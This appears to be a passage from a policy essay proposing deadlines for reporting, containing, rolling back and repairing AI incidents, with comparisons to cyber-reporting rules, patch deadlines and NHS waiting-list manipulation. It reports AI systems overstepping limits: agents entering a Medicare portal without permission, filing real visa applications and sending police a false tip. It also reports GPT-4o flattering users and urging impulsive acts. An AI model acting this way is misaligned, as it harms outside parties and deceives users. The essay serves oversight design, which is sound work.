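Short deadlines can also take people away from responding to the incident. India requires notice of a cyber incident within six hours, which Healey calls especially onerous. In the United States, the number of recipients may be a bigger burden than the time limit. Healey cites the federal government's count of 22 agencies with cyber reporting requirements, 13 forms and 10 websites. Only three of the agencies accept another agency's form. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an electricity or water company can owe several reports on one incident, each with its own deadline and definition. An AI developer in January 2027 could similarly owe reports in New York, Illinois, California and Brussels.

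Forms also tend to grow. In November 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added questions to its voluntary form based on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Such details help analysts compare attacks, but an engineer can rarely supply them on the first day. As a sensible safeguard, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023) puts some fields in a separate section and tells authorities to make them optional or to say which organisations must fill them in.

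The usual reply is that a first notice need only be a paragraph. For the Medicare breach, OpenAI could have written something like this on 12 August:

> On 19 June one of our internal AI agents entered your Medicare statistics portal without permission and downloaded files. We do not yet know whether they contained personal information. The flaw it used may still be open. Please call us on this number at any hour.

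Anyone who had read the internal record could have written that in ten minutes, and it contains nearly everything Services Australia needed to start securing the portal. Unnecessary notices of this length also take little time to read. To use invented numbers, if a regulator received 300 notices a year and 270 of them turned out not to matter, reading those 270 at 20 minutes each would take 90 hours, a little over two weeks of one official's time.

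A one-paragraph initial report takes little work only if courts cannot treat it as an admission and companies can send it to one address on one form. Without that legal protection, several lawyers may spend a day on it. If lawmakers cannot meet both conditions, the critics of short deadlines have a good case.

### How short the first limit should be

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require AI providers to report an incident that threatens national security within 24 hours of discovering it, so that a government agency can coordinate emergency containment if necessary. How such incidents are defined affects how hard this deadline is to meet. In a summary of the proposal, Apollo Research points out that staff lose time working out whether a complicated definition applies, and that a broad one creates unnecessary work.

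Industry groups want longer deadlines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Global Cyber Incident Reporting* argues against any limit below 72 hours. It also warns that companies forced to share information with authorities tend to share less, especially when the law gives them little protection from liability. The Chamber has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but this warning is plausible, and the British callers whose lawyers kept them quiet are an example.

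The two sides disagree partly because they have different documents in mind. Nobody can explain an AI agent's behaviour in 24 hours, but a developer needs much less time to say that an agent entered a named company's server. The Chamber itself distinguishes notification from reporting, which suggests a compromise of 24 hours for a notice of a few sentences and 72 hours for a report that describes the incident properly. The Cyber Resilience Act has the same two limits, so companies that sell software in Europe will have some practice with them.

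Even so, the shorter limit is worth having only where somebody can act on the notice. If a CV-sorting system has disadvantaged women for two years, a notice at 24 hours is about as useful as one at 72.

### The visa applications and the federal response

The American federal government took up AI incident reporting in the autumn of 2026, at first by agreement with the industry. The White House announced an executive order and an industry accord on 29 September. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI.)

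That approach lasted about ten days. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications that one of its models had filed on the department's real website. Curi, Caputo and Fried report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September.

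Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July and identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

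The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, responded on 9 October that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It said this was "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

The demand is hard to apply as a deadline because the statement did not define an incident or identify an event that starts the clock. Curi and colleagues add that it did not cover enforcement or penalties. If "late September" means 21 to 30 September, Anthropic told the State Department 8 to 17 days after discovering the incidents. That is slow by the standard of "immediately", but Anthropic may have spent some of the time working out what its models had done and to whom. A company in that position cannot tell from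 the statement whether to send a notice on the first day or after checking.

Faster disclosure would not have removed most of the delay either. As with the Medicare portal, the larger problem was that nobody had looked. The false tip went undetected for at least nine weeks, and the May visa application for about four months.

In mid-October the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten practices range from preparing for an incident to reporting it, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share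 information publicly.

The guidance defines incidents much more broadly than the state laws do. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not they affect an outsider. If someone tricks the agent with hidden instructions, that is not a control incident, though it may still be a cybersecurity incident. The visa applications would probably qualify as control incidents. So might an escape that staff stop inside the developer's own network, which California's law would usually not cover. The guidance also defines near misses and advises developers to score incidents by severity, but it leaves developing the scores to future work.

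On 2 November NIST announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the agency's cybersecurity response guidelines among the next steps. The only binding federal deadline is still a draft, and it would apply to a different group of companies. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes a rule under a 2022 law that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed the legal deadline for finishing the rule, which was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino.

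Michael's process is therefore the most likely place for a federal deadline on AI incidents. He could make the October demand workable by replacing "immediately" with a number of hours, specifying when the clock starts, and giving a single address for reports.

### A sample schedule

The schedule below is for incidents in Tiers 1 and 2, such as a death or an agent's entry into another party's system. Tier 3 incidents could go into a periodic summary. As proposed earlier, the clock starts no later than when someone at the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred.

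| Stage | Due | Must state | May be "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | 24 hours after the clock starts | Who is reporting, with a phone number that someone answers at all hours; what the model did; when the developer learned of it; which outsiders the developer knows to be affected, and whether it has warned them | When the activity began; whether it has stopped; who else it affected; the cause |
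| Second report | 72 hours after the clock starts | The model and version; whether the activity has stopped; the times of the main events so far; the harm found so far; the tier, and the facts behind it | The full extent of the harm; the cause |
| Updates | Every four weeks until the final report, and within 24 hours of any fact that raises the tier or reveals a new group of victims | What has changed; for each earlier "unknown", the answer or the work under way to find it | Anything still under investigation |
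| Account of the cause | 60 days after the clock starts, even if the incident is unresolved | The best explanation so far and the evidence for it; which safeguards failed; related near misses | The cause, if the developer lists the explanations it has ruled out |
| Final report | 60 days after resolution | The confirmed cause; the repair, and evidence that it works; corrections to earlier reports | Only facts that nobody can now recover, with the reason |

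The 60-day account of the cause is the main change from the EU code, and it follows the nuclear rule. A developer that keeps an incident open for a year would still have to explain the cause after 60 days.

Reporting rules should define "unknown", or developers will use it as their standard answer. It should mean that nobody at the company knows the answer, not that the lawyers have yet to approve one. A developer that has not looked should have to write "not yet checked". A regulator that saw five such answers in a 72-hour report would know that the investigation had barely begun, which would not be clear if the developer had written "unknown".

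Some incidents will end before the final report is due. If the developer fixes the fault within a week, it should be able to combine the account of the cause with the final report. If it turns out that no incident happened, the developer can retract the notice and file no further reports.

If this schedule had applied to the Medicare breach, and the clock had started with OpenAI's internal record of 12 August, Services Australia would have received its paragraph by 13 August, four weeks before the actual email. The account of the cause would have been due on 11 October.

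## Setting deadlines for restricting, rolling back and fixing an AI system

A developer could send all those reports on time while the model that caused the incident kept running. Containing an incident, rolling a model back and fixing the fault therefore need their own rules. OpenAI had to do all three in spring 2025 and published the dates.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was noticeably more flattering. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about users' mental health. The company gives this sequence:

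- *Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April.* The update goes out to users.
- *Sunday 27 April.* After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.
- *Monday 28 April.* OpenAI starts to restore the previous version. This takes about 24 hours, because engineers want to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.
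- *Friday 2 May.* OpenAI publishes an "early assessment" of the cause and is still working on longer-term improvements.

The prompt change was a containment measure. OpenAI said it removed much of the harm within hours, but not all of it. A 24-hour deadline for "responding", counted from that Sunday, would have been generous for the prompt change, too short for the rollback and meaningless for the repair.

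The repair was slow because OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, so there was no single mistake to correct. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal, which trained the model towards answers that users liked. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

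OpenAI's tests had also failed to detect the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. If OpenAI had fixed the model and rerun only those tests, a good result would not have shown that the flattery was gone.

Repairs go faster when the fault lies outside the model. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. Four days later xAI blamed an update that had brought back old instructions, including one telling the bot not to be afraid of offending people. The update had been live for about 16 hours. xAI disabled the bot's public replies, removed the old code and said the underlying model was not at fault. Outsiders could see that the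 posts had stopped, but they could not check xAI's explanation of the cause.

### Containment

A developer can contain an incident without knowing its cause by cutting the AI system's network access, revoking its passwords and access keys, disabling one feature or switching the whole system off. A company that deploys someone else's model can disconnect it from the company's own systems without waiting for the developer. The victim can sometimes act first, as Hugging Face did in July. A containment duty should therefore bind deployers as well as developers, each for the parts it controls.

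An outsider can often confirm containment of a public system by trying to use the disabled feature. The owner of an attacked server can check whether the traffic has stopped. If a model runs only inside the developer's network, a regulator must rely almost entirely on the developer's own records.

Acting quickly can destroy evidence. Shutting down an agent may erase its working memory, and changing a prompt may make it impossible to reproduce what happened. Article 73 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, prohibits a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later study of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. This covers investigations but does not clearly cover an emergency shutdown. A containment rule should require the developer to save the logs, the prompt, the settings and a copy of the model where it can,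 but should never make the developer wait for permission to shut the system down.

### Rollback

To roll back a model, the developer sends users' requests to an earlier version it has kept. It also has to restore that version's prompt, filters and tool settings, and find enough computing capacity to run it. Only the company that hosts the model can do this. Outsiders can check the rollback by asking the system the same questions before and after, provided the two versions answer them differently. They need to ask each question many times because a model's answers to the same question vary.

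Sometimes a rollback does no good or does harm:

- *The earlier version has the same fault.* OpenAI could go back to the previous GPT-4o because the problem came with the update. If a fault has gone unnoticed for a year, every version the developer has kept may share it.
- *The earlier version has other faults.* Restoring it may reopen a security hole that the newer one had closed.
- *Users depend on the newer version.* A clinic may have tested its software only with the current model, and the old one may read its records differently. Even ordinary users can object to a switch. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.
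- *The weights are public.* The developer can take down its own download page, warn users and release a corrected version, but it cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

Because a rollback is sometimes the wrong response, it is better for the law to require developers to stop the harmful behaviour and let them choose whether to restrict the system, roll it back or switch it off.

### Why a model is harder to patch than a program

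When ordinary software goes wrong, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, change them and rerun the program on the input that caused the problem. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no small group of them contains an instruction to flatter. Developers have four main ways to change a model's behaviour. The times below are rough and depend on the size of the model and the company.

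| Change | Usual time | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Minutes to hours | Adds or removes standing instructions | The model may not follow them in long or unusual conversations |
| Filter | Hours to days | A separate program blocks certain requests or answers | Rewording can get past it, and it also blocks harmless uses |
| Further training | Days to weeks | Adjusts the model with examples of better behaviour | The model may improve only on cases like the examples, or get worse at something else |
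| Retraining | Months | Removes the suspected cause from the training process and starts again | Very expensive, and the new model may have faults of its own |

A prompt change or filter is usually a stopgap that a sensible developer would use while working on a more durable fix. The exception is a case like Grok's, where bad instructions were the fault, so correcting them addresses the fault itself.

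After any of these changes, the developer has to test whether the behaviour comes back. This takes more trials than people tend to expect. Suppose that a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000. If the developer patches the model and runs 100 test conversations without seeing the fault, it has learned almost nothing, since an unpatched model would pass the same test about 90 per cent of the time:

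0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

After 3,000 clean conversations, the chance that an unpatched model would have done as well is down to 5 per cent:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.050

In general, it takes about 3/*p* clean trials to rule out, with this much confidence, a fault that occurs at rate *p*. This holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conversations in which the fault appeared. If the fault appears only after an hour of conversation, 3,000 short exchanges will not reveal it.

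The developer also has to look for new faults caused by the fix. A model trained to flatter less may become curt or start contradicting people who are right. The obvious safeguard is to rerun all the tests from before the original release, compare the results, and add a test for the original fault. OpenAI promised to add such a test for flattery.

### The American catalogue of exploited flaws

Nobody has measured how AI developers respond to a deadline for repairs, because no such deadline has been in force. The closest measured precedent is software patching. In November 2021 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, began a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers were known to be using, and set a deadline for federal agencies to fix each one. CISA (2025) urges every organisation to do the same, but the deadlines bind only federal civilian agencies.

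Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, measured how many organisations met these deadlines. His employer, the security company Bitsight, scanned the internet-facing systems of more than a million organisations in 2023 for about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue. Most deadlines were three weeks, and some were one week, two weeks or six months. Organisations fixed only 40 per cent of the flaws in time, and took about 175 days to fix half of them. Sixteen flaws had no timely fixes in the data.

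On average, federal agencies fixed 63 per cent more of the flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, a gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week limit, agencies met the deadline in 53.6 per cent of cases, compared with 34.2 per cent for other organisations.

The dates bound only the agencies, so the gap is some evidence that a binding deadline speeds up repairs, though federal agencies may also have had bigger security teams or better tools. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a date. The Welsh ambulance services also had a target without consequences, and they barely improved. Perhaps regular reporting to CISA put some pressure on the agencies that the Welsh services did not face.

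A CISA official told Congress that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of catalogued flaws in two years, The Record reported. We can't calculate a success rate from that figure without knowing how many instances there were and how many of them agencies fixed on time.

Outside government, performance has recently got worse. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, Verizon found that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed 26 per cent of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11, which may explain much of the decline.

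### The new American deadlines of 2026

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the old rule with one that sets the deadline by asking four yes-or-no questions. Are attackers known to be using the flaw? Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network? Can attackers automate the attack? Would it give them total control, or only partial? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations, which fit into a smaller table:

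| | Hard to automate, partial control | Hard to automate, total control | Easy to automate, partial control | Easy to automate, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, publicly reachable | 14 days | 3 days, plus check | 3 days | 3 days, plus check |
| Known attacks, not reachable | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus check |
| No known attacks, publicly reachable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
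| No known attacks, not reachable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

In this table, containing a system can extend the deadline for repairing it. If an agency disconnects the system from public networks, the deadline goes from 3 days to 14 for a flaw that gives attackers partial control and is easy for them to automate. It goes from 3 days to 60 for a flaw that would give total control but that nobody is yet known to be using. The worst flaws keep the 3-day deadline even on a disconnected system. AI rules could similarly give a developer that has cut its agent off from the internet more time to find the cause than one that has only added a filter.

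The "check" is a search for signs that someone has already broken in. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* explains that a patch rarely removes an intruder who is already inside. Rolling back a model also does not undo what its agents have done. Stolen passwords still work, a false police tip is still on file, and another copy of the agent may have done the same thing elsewhere. A developer should have to look for such problems within a few days of containing an incident.

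Agencies must apply the new limits by 7 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how many they will meet. CISA (2026) justifies the limits partly by the risk that AI will shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls them "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch. FedRAMP (2026) is nevertheless making cloud providers adopt matching rules by the same date.

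Wiley's second objection matters more for AI. Edwards notes that a flaw entered the old catalogue only if a remedy was available. Agencies therefore only had to install a remedy that already existed, and they still often missed the deadline. An AI developer with a misbehaving model has to develop the remedy first.

This suggests that a fixed deadline would suit the installation of a fix that an AI developer has already made. If a developer releases a corrected model, companies running older copies could have 14 days to switch, or 3 days if the old model is doing serious harm. They would need a right to ask for more time if the corrected version broke something important.

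### Project Zero and patches that leave the flaw open

Google's Project Zero sets deadlines for developing a fix. Its researchers look for flaws in widely used software, Google's included, and report them privately to the maker. After 90 days they publish the details whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw, so a slow company risks both embarrassment and attacks on its customers. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

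When the team started in 2014, some makers took more than six months to fix a flaw. Willis (2020) reported that by 2019 they were fixing 97.7 per cent of the flaws by the deadline. There was no comparison group, and the industry may have been getting faster anyway, but a change of that size makes it hard to argue that fixed repair deadlines never work.

Recent results are weaker. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* covers flaws reported from June 2025 onwards. Counting each report once, 24 of the 38 were fixed within 90 days and another nine between days 92 and 103. In Project Zero's list for 2026, *Reporting Transparency*, 46 reports had passed their deadline by 3 November, and makers had fixed 37 (80 per cent) in time. Six were still open, five of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products. The mix of products differs from year to year and the numbers are small, so these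 figures do not prove that makers have become slower since 2019.

The apparent bunching of nine fixes just after day 90 could come from companies using all the time they have or from a release calendar. All nine fell within the 14 extra days that Google Project Zero (2019) allows if the maker commits to releasing a fix in that period. Seven came from Microsoft, five of them on its regular monthly patch days.

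A more serious problem is that many patches did not work properly. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reports that a quarter of the flaws attackers exploited before a patch existed were closely related to flaws already made public. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 such flaws detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws already patched. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* puts the figure for all of 2022 at 17 out of 41.

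Stone describes how this happened. The makers of Windows and of Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome browser) blocked the route that the first attack took but left the underlying flaw, and attackers found another way to reach it. A patch for Apple's iPhone software checked whether a number was too large but not whether it was too small. The makers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016.

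These figures cover only detected attacks, and most of the earlier flaws may not have been under Project Zero's deadline, so the figures cannot show that time pressure caused the bad patches. But Willis wrote that makers too often responded by "papering over the cracks", and he worried that pushing for speed could make this worse.

Partly for this reason, Project Zero began in 2020 to wait the full 90 days before publishing details, even if a patch appeared sooner, so that a maker who finished early could use the remaining time to look for related flaws and get the patch to users. If the patch was incomplete, the researchers added the new details to the old report, which might already be public, and gave the maker no new deadline. Google Project Zero's current *90+30 policy* generally gives users another 30 days to install a patch before the details come out.

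AI developers can make the same mistake as Microsoft. Suppose Anthropic had responded to the visa applications by training its model never to submit forms on the State Department's website. That patch would have stopped the applications, but it would not have prevented another model from sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Both incidents involved a model treating a real website as a place to practise. A proper repair has to correct that behaviour, and testing it has to include other websites, forms and wordings.

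A patch protects people only once they have it. Willis (2025) complains about the long delay between makers of chips and other components issuing a fix and phone companies passing it on. In one case on the 2025 list, Samsung fixed a flaw on 7 October, and the first phone known to have the fix got it on 28 October. A company that hosts its own model can update it for every user at once, but if a model's weights are public, some copies may never be fixed.

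### What the law requires

Article 73 of the AI Act sets no number of days for corrective action, but Articles 20 and 79 address its timing. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty along with the other requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 79, as adopted in 2024, if a national authority finds that a system that presents a risk breaks the rules, it must order the system corrected, withdrawn or recalled within a period the authority chooses, up to 15 working days. That period starts with the official finding, which could come months after the incident.

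For general-purpose models, *Article 93* of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also ask for mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk across the EU. The article uses the word "request", but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as a power to require action. The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make commitments that the provider offers there legally binding.

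WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and will use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. Such dialogues are a reasonable way to settle how a developer should document its tests, but they are far too slow when an agent is loose on someone else's network. Article 93 does not require a provider to act before the Commission asks.

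American state law leaves out even more. California's SB 53 lets the state seek a fine from a developer that fails to report, but it doesn't give any agency the power to order a model offline. A developer could report an uncontrolled agent to the Office of Emergency Services within 24 hours, leave it running, and still meet every deadline in the act.

### Deadlines for containment and dated plans for repair

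Containment is quick and urgent enough for a fixed time limit. The limits below use the tiers proposed earlier and start running at the same moment as the time limit for the first report. The numbers are based on judgement because no study compares one containment limit with another.

| Duty | Latest time | What the developer must be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a Tier 1 incident | 4 hours | A record of what it cut off and when, and a test showing that the behaviour has stopped |
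| Contain a Tier 2 incident | 24 hours | The same |
| Replace any stopgap with a rollback or a firm restriction | 72 hours | The version now running, or the feature now disabled |
| Check for leftover damage | 72 hours | Accounts, passwords, files and outside systems that the model touched |
| File a repair plan | 14 days | The suspected causes, the tests to come, a date for each step and the person responsible |
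| Review the plan | With each four-weekly update | Dates met, dates moved and the reasons |

Four hours is enough time to wake somebody who is allowed to disconnect an agent, but not to consult every customer. The developer should therefore be free to disable one tool or cut off one group of users instead of shutting down the whole service, as long as that stops the harm. In a few cases switching the system off is dangerous, for instance if a hospital relies on it and has no substitute ready. The developer should then be able to use a weaker restriction and tell the authority why.

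The 72-hour limit on stopgaps is for cases like GPT-4o. OpenAI's prompt change was a good first step, but it left some of the harm, and a developer that faced only a containment deadline might have stopped there. OpenAI finished its rollback about two days after it recognised the problem, on one of the most widely used services in the world, so three days is demanding but not unreasonable. A developer that has switched the system off completely has no stopgap to replace, so it faces no deadline for restoring an older version.

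The developer can include its plan for a lasting repair in the updates it already has to provide, so the plan adds little paperwork. The plan would list the likely causes and when the developer expects to have tested each one. If the first explanation turns out to be wrong, the developer can revise the plan instead of pretending to have finished.

One objection to letting a company move its repair date is that it will keep moving it, and the fault may still be there after six months of updates. Engineers prioritize work that has a hard deadline, and Project Zero's early results suggest that setting one gets repairs done.

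One way to discourage delay is to keep the restriction in place until the repair passes its tests, so that the developer loses customers or the use of its own model for every week it is late. This works badly if nobody misses what the restriction blocks, so the authority should be able to tighten it after, say, two missed dates, or send in an outside expert to find out why the work has stalled. The original dates should stay on the record, and a failed patch should not entitle the developer to a new plan with new dates, just as Project Zero gives no new deadline for an incomplete fix. The rule must also specify who may close the case, because none of this helps if the developer can simply announce that the repair has worked.

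The objection is right about incidents caused by ordinary code or a bad instruction, as xAI said was the case with Grok. These are normal software faults with known remedies, so developers can reasonably be given a fixed limit of perhaps 30 days from identifying the cause, including time to look for variants. To stop developers from delaying the diagnosis, the 30 days would start no later than the 60-day account of the cause, unless the developer can show that the fault lies in the model itself.

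## Deciding what pauses and what stops the clock

A developer with 30 days to repair a fault can meet the deadline without working faster if it can decide which days count or when the case is closed. It can pause the clock when work could have continued, or close the case before the problem is solved. Hospitals have done both, usually through database entries that looked routine.

### Patients marked as unavailable

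Waiting-list clocks need some pauses. A patient who is abroad for a month cannot have an operation then, and counting that month against the hospital would be unfair. English hospital trusts could therefore temporarily "suspend" such patients.

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, began its 2001 inquiry into improperly adjusted NHS waiting lists with six trusts and added three that came to light later. Accountancy Age's *NHS waiting lists 'manipulated'* (2001) reports that the inquiry covered the four years to January 2001. The auditors looked only at trusts already under suspicion, so they could not establish how common the practice was.

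In *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists*, the National Audit Office proposed a screening test to find other cases. The Department of Health was to investigate any trust that had suspended more than 10 per cent of its patients and had more than 2 per cent waiting over 12 months. Thirteen trusts met both conditions, including one in Bath where an investigation had already begun (Hansard, 2002). The test makes sense because a trust with many long waits has a reason to hide them and can do so by suspending patients.

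Later checks found more errors than proven fraud. According to *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a spot check of 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at three, and errors in 30 per cent of the waiting-list indicators examined. In 2014 the National Audit Office reviewed 650 cases at seven trusts. BBC's *NHS waiting time data for elective surgery 'unreliable'* reports that the auditors could not tell whether the errors they found were deliberate, but that overall the errors concealed delays. Random errors would lengthen recorded waits about as often as they shortened them, so errors that mostly run in one direction are suspicious even without proof of intent.

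The best-documented misuse of pauses was in Scotland's NHS. Rules introduced in 2008 stopped the clock while a patient was unavailable for medical reasons or for "social" ones, such as work or a holiday. Under the previous system, unavailable patients could lose their guarantee of a maximum wait altogether. In 2011 NHS Lothian, the health board for the Edinburgh area, entered false periods of unavailability to appear to meet its targets. Audit Scotland's *Management of patients on NHS waiting lists* (2013) cites an investigation that found managers had put too much pressure on staff to find ways around the system. Some patients waited longer than they should have without knowing that their clock had stopped.

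Audit Scotland checked whether other boards had done the same. Its consultants extracted records for April to December 2011, including almost 273,000 entries that added or changed a period of unavailability, and the auditors sampled patient records at six boards. Among people waiting for inpatient treatment, the share marked as socially unavailable had risen from 11 per cent in 2008 to just over 30 per cent in June 2011, while target times were getting shorter. Around the time the Lothian case came to light, that share began to fall and the percentage of patients waiting more than 12 weeks began to rise.

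Although this looks like concealment, the auditors found only a few clearly improper pauses. They could not tell whether these came from error, inconsistent reading of the rules or manipulation, because most of the records gave too little information. They also lacked the data to check whether staff tended to enter a pause just before a patient would have missed the target. Some pauses were strange whatever the motive. At NHS Highland, 6 of 23 sampled records had a pause with no end date, and at NHS Grampian 300 patients on the list had four or more separate pauses.

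A pause can hide a shortage even when it is recorded honestly. In September 2013, 41 per cent of patients who were unavailable at their own request wanted a specific doctor or hospital, according to Audit Scotland (2013). These patients had made a choice, but they were also waiting because that doctor or hospital had no free places. If the clock stops for all of them, the figures no longer show where the health service needs more staff.

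### The waiting lists in Phoenix

In 2014 a whistle-blower alleged that 40 veterans had died waiting for appointments at the Phoenix hospital system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and others alleged that it kept a "secret" waiting list. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) took a statistical sample of 226 veterans' first primary care appointments and compared the official waits with the patients' records. The official average wait was 24 days, but the inspectors calculated 115, although at least a quarter of the veterans had received some other care at Phoenix, such as in the emergency room.

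Much of the missing time passed before the official clock started. The inspectors' final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), counted over 3,500 veterans who were waiting for appointments but not on the official list. Of 79 staff interviewed, 28 had printed or received paper records of patients. Staff kept these records in their desks for days or weeks before entering the names.

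Other staff restarted the clock. The VA measured some waits from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen. Suppose a veteran asks on 1 March for the earliest possible appointment and gets one on 10 May. If the clerk enters 10 May as the desired date, the recorded wait is zero instead of 70 days. Thirty staff admitted entering wrong dates that made waits appear to be zero. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date.

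The inspectors reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 clinically significant delays linked to access or scheduling. Six of those 28 patients had died, but the inspectors could not conclusively attribute the deaths to the lack of timely care. The "secret list" may also have been less deliberate than its name suggests. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017), searches of about a million emails and other files found no intentional misconduct over the list or the figures. The effect on a veteran whose name was on a printout in somebody's desk was the same whether or not anyone intended it.

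### Removing patients from the English list

Since 2025, British politicians have argued about a practice called validation, in which hospitals check their waiting lists and remove entries that should not be there. Critics suspect that some hospitals remove people who still need treatment.

Much of the argument concerns a figure called "unreported removals", which analysts calculate from the published totals:

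unreported removals = list at start + new cases − completed cases − list at end

The "cases" are referrals, and one patient can have several. *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (Watson and Fisher, 2025) puts the average at 244,578 a month between April 2023 and March 2025, or about 3 per cent of the list. In May 2025 hospitals reported completing only 86 cases for every 100 new referrals, yet the list shrank by 29,814, a fall that completed cases alone could not have produced.

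There is a good defence of validation, because lists contain duplicates and people who have moved away, had private treatment or died. Montgomery (2026) checked every entry on one London waiting list for ADHD assessments and reports in *It's the Data Wot Won It* that 151 of the 559 patients (27 per cent) were unsuitable. Some lived outside the borough, and others had been referred for something else. Leaving them on the list would have wasted appointments that other patients needed.

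Unreported removals are also a poor measure of validation. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) explains that many are completed cases that a hospital recorded too late for the monthly return. Unreported removals made up 17 per cent of all removals before the pandemic and 14 per cent since 2021, so the present level is not new. In 2025, at least 73 per cent of unreported removals involved some hospital care, compared with at least 87 per cent of reported completions. But "some care" can mean one outpatient appointment, which doesn't show that the patient no longer needed treatment.

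Critics have a stronger argument about incentives. Ministers told Parliament that the NHS paid £33 for each additional stopped clock above an agreed baseline and spent £32.5 million on validation in 2025–26, according to answers compiled by Andrew (2026), the opposition's health spokesman. If all that money was spent at the £33 rate, it paid for about 986,000 stopped clocks. The Department of Health and Social Care said it did not hold the number of cases removed through validation.

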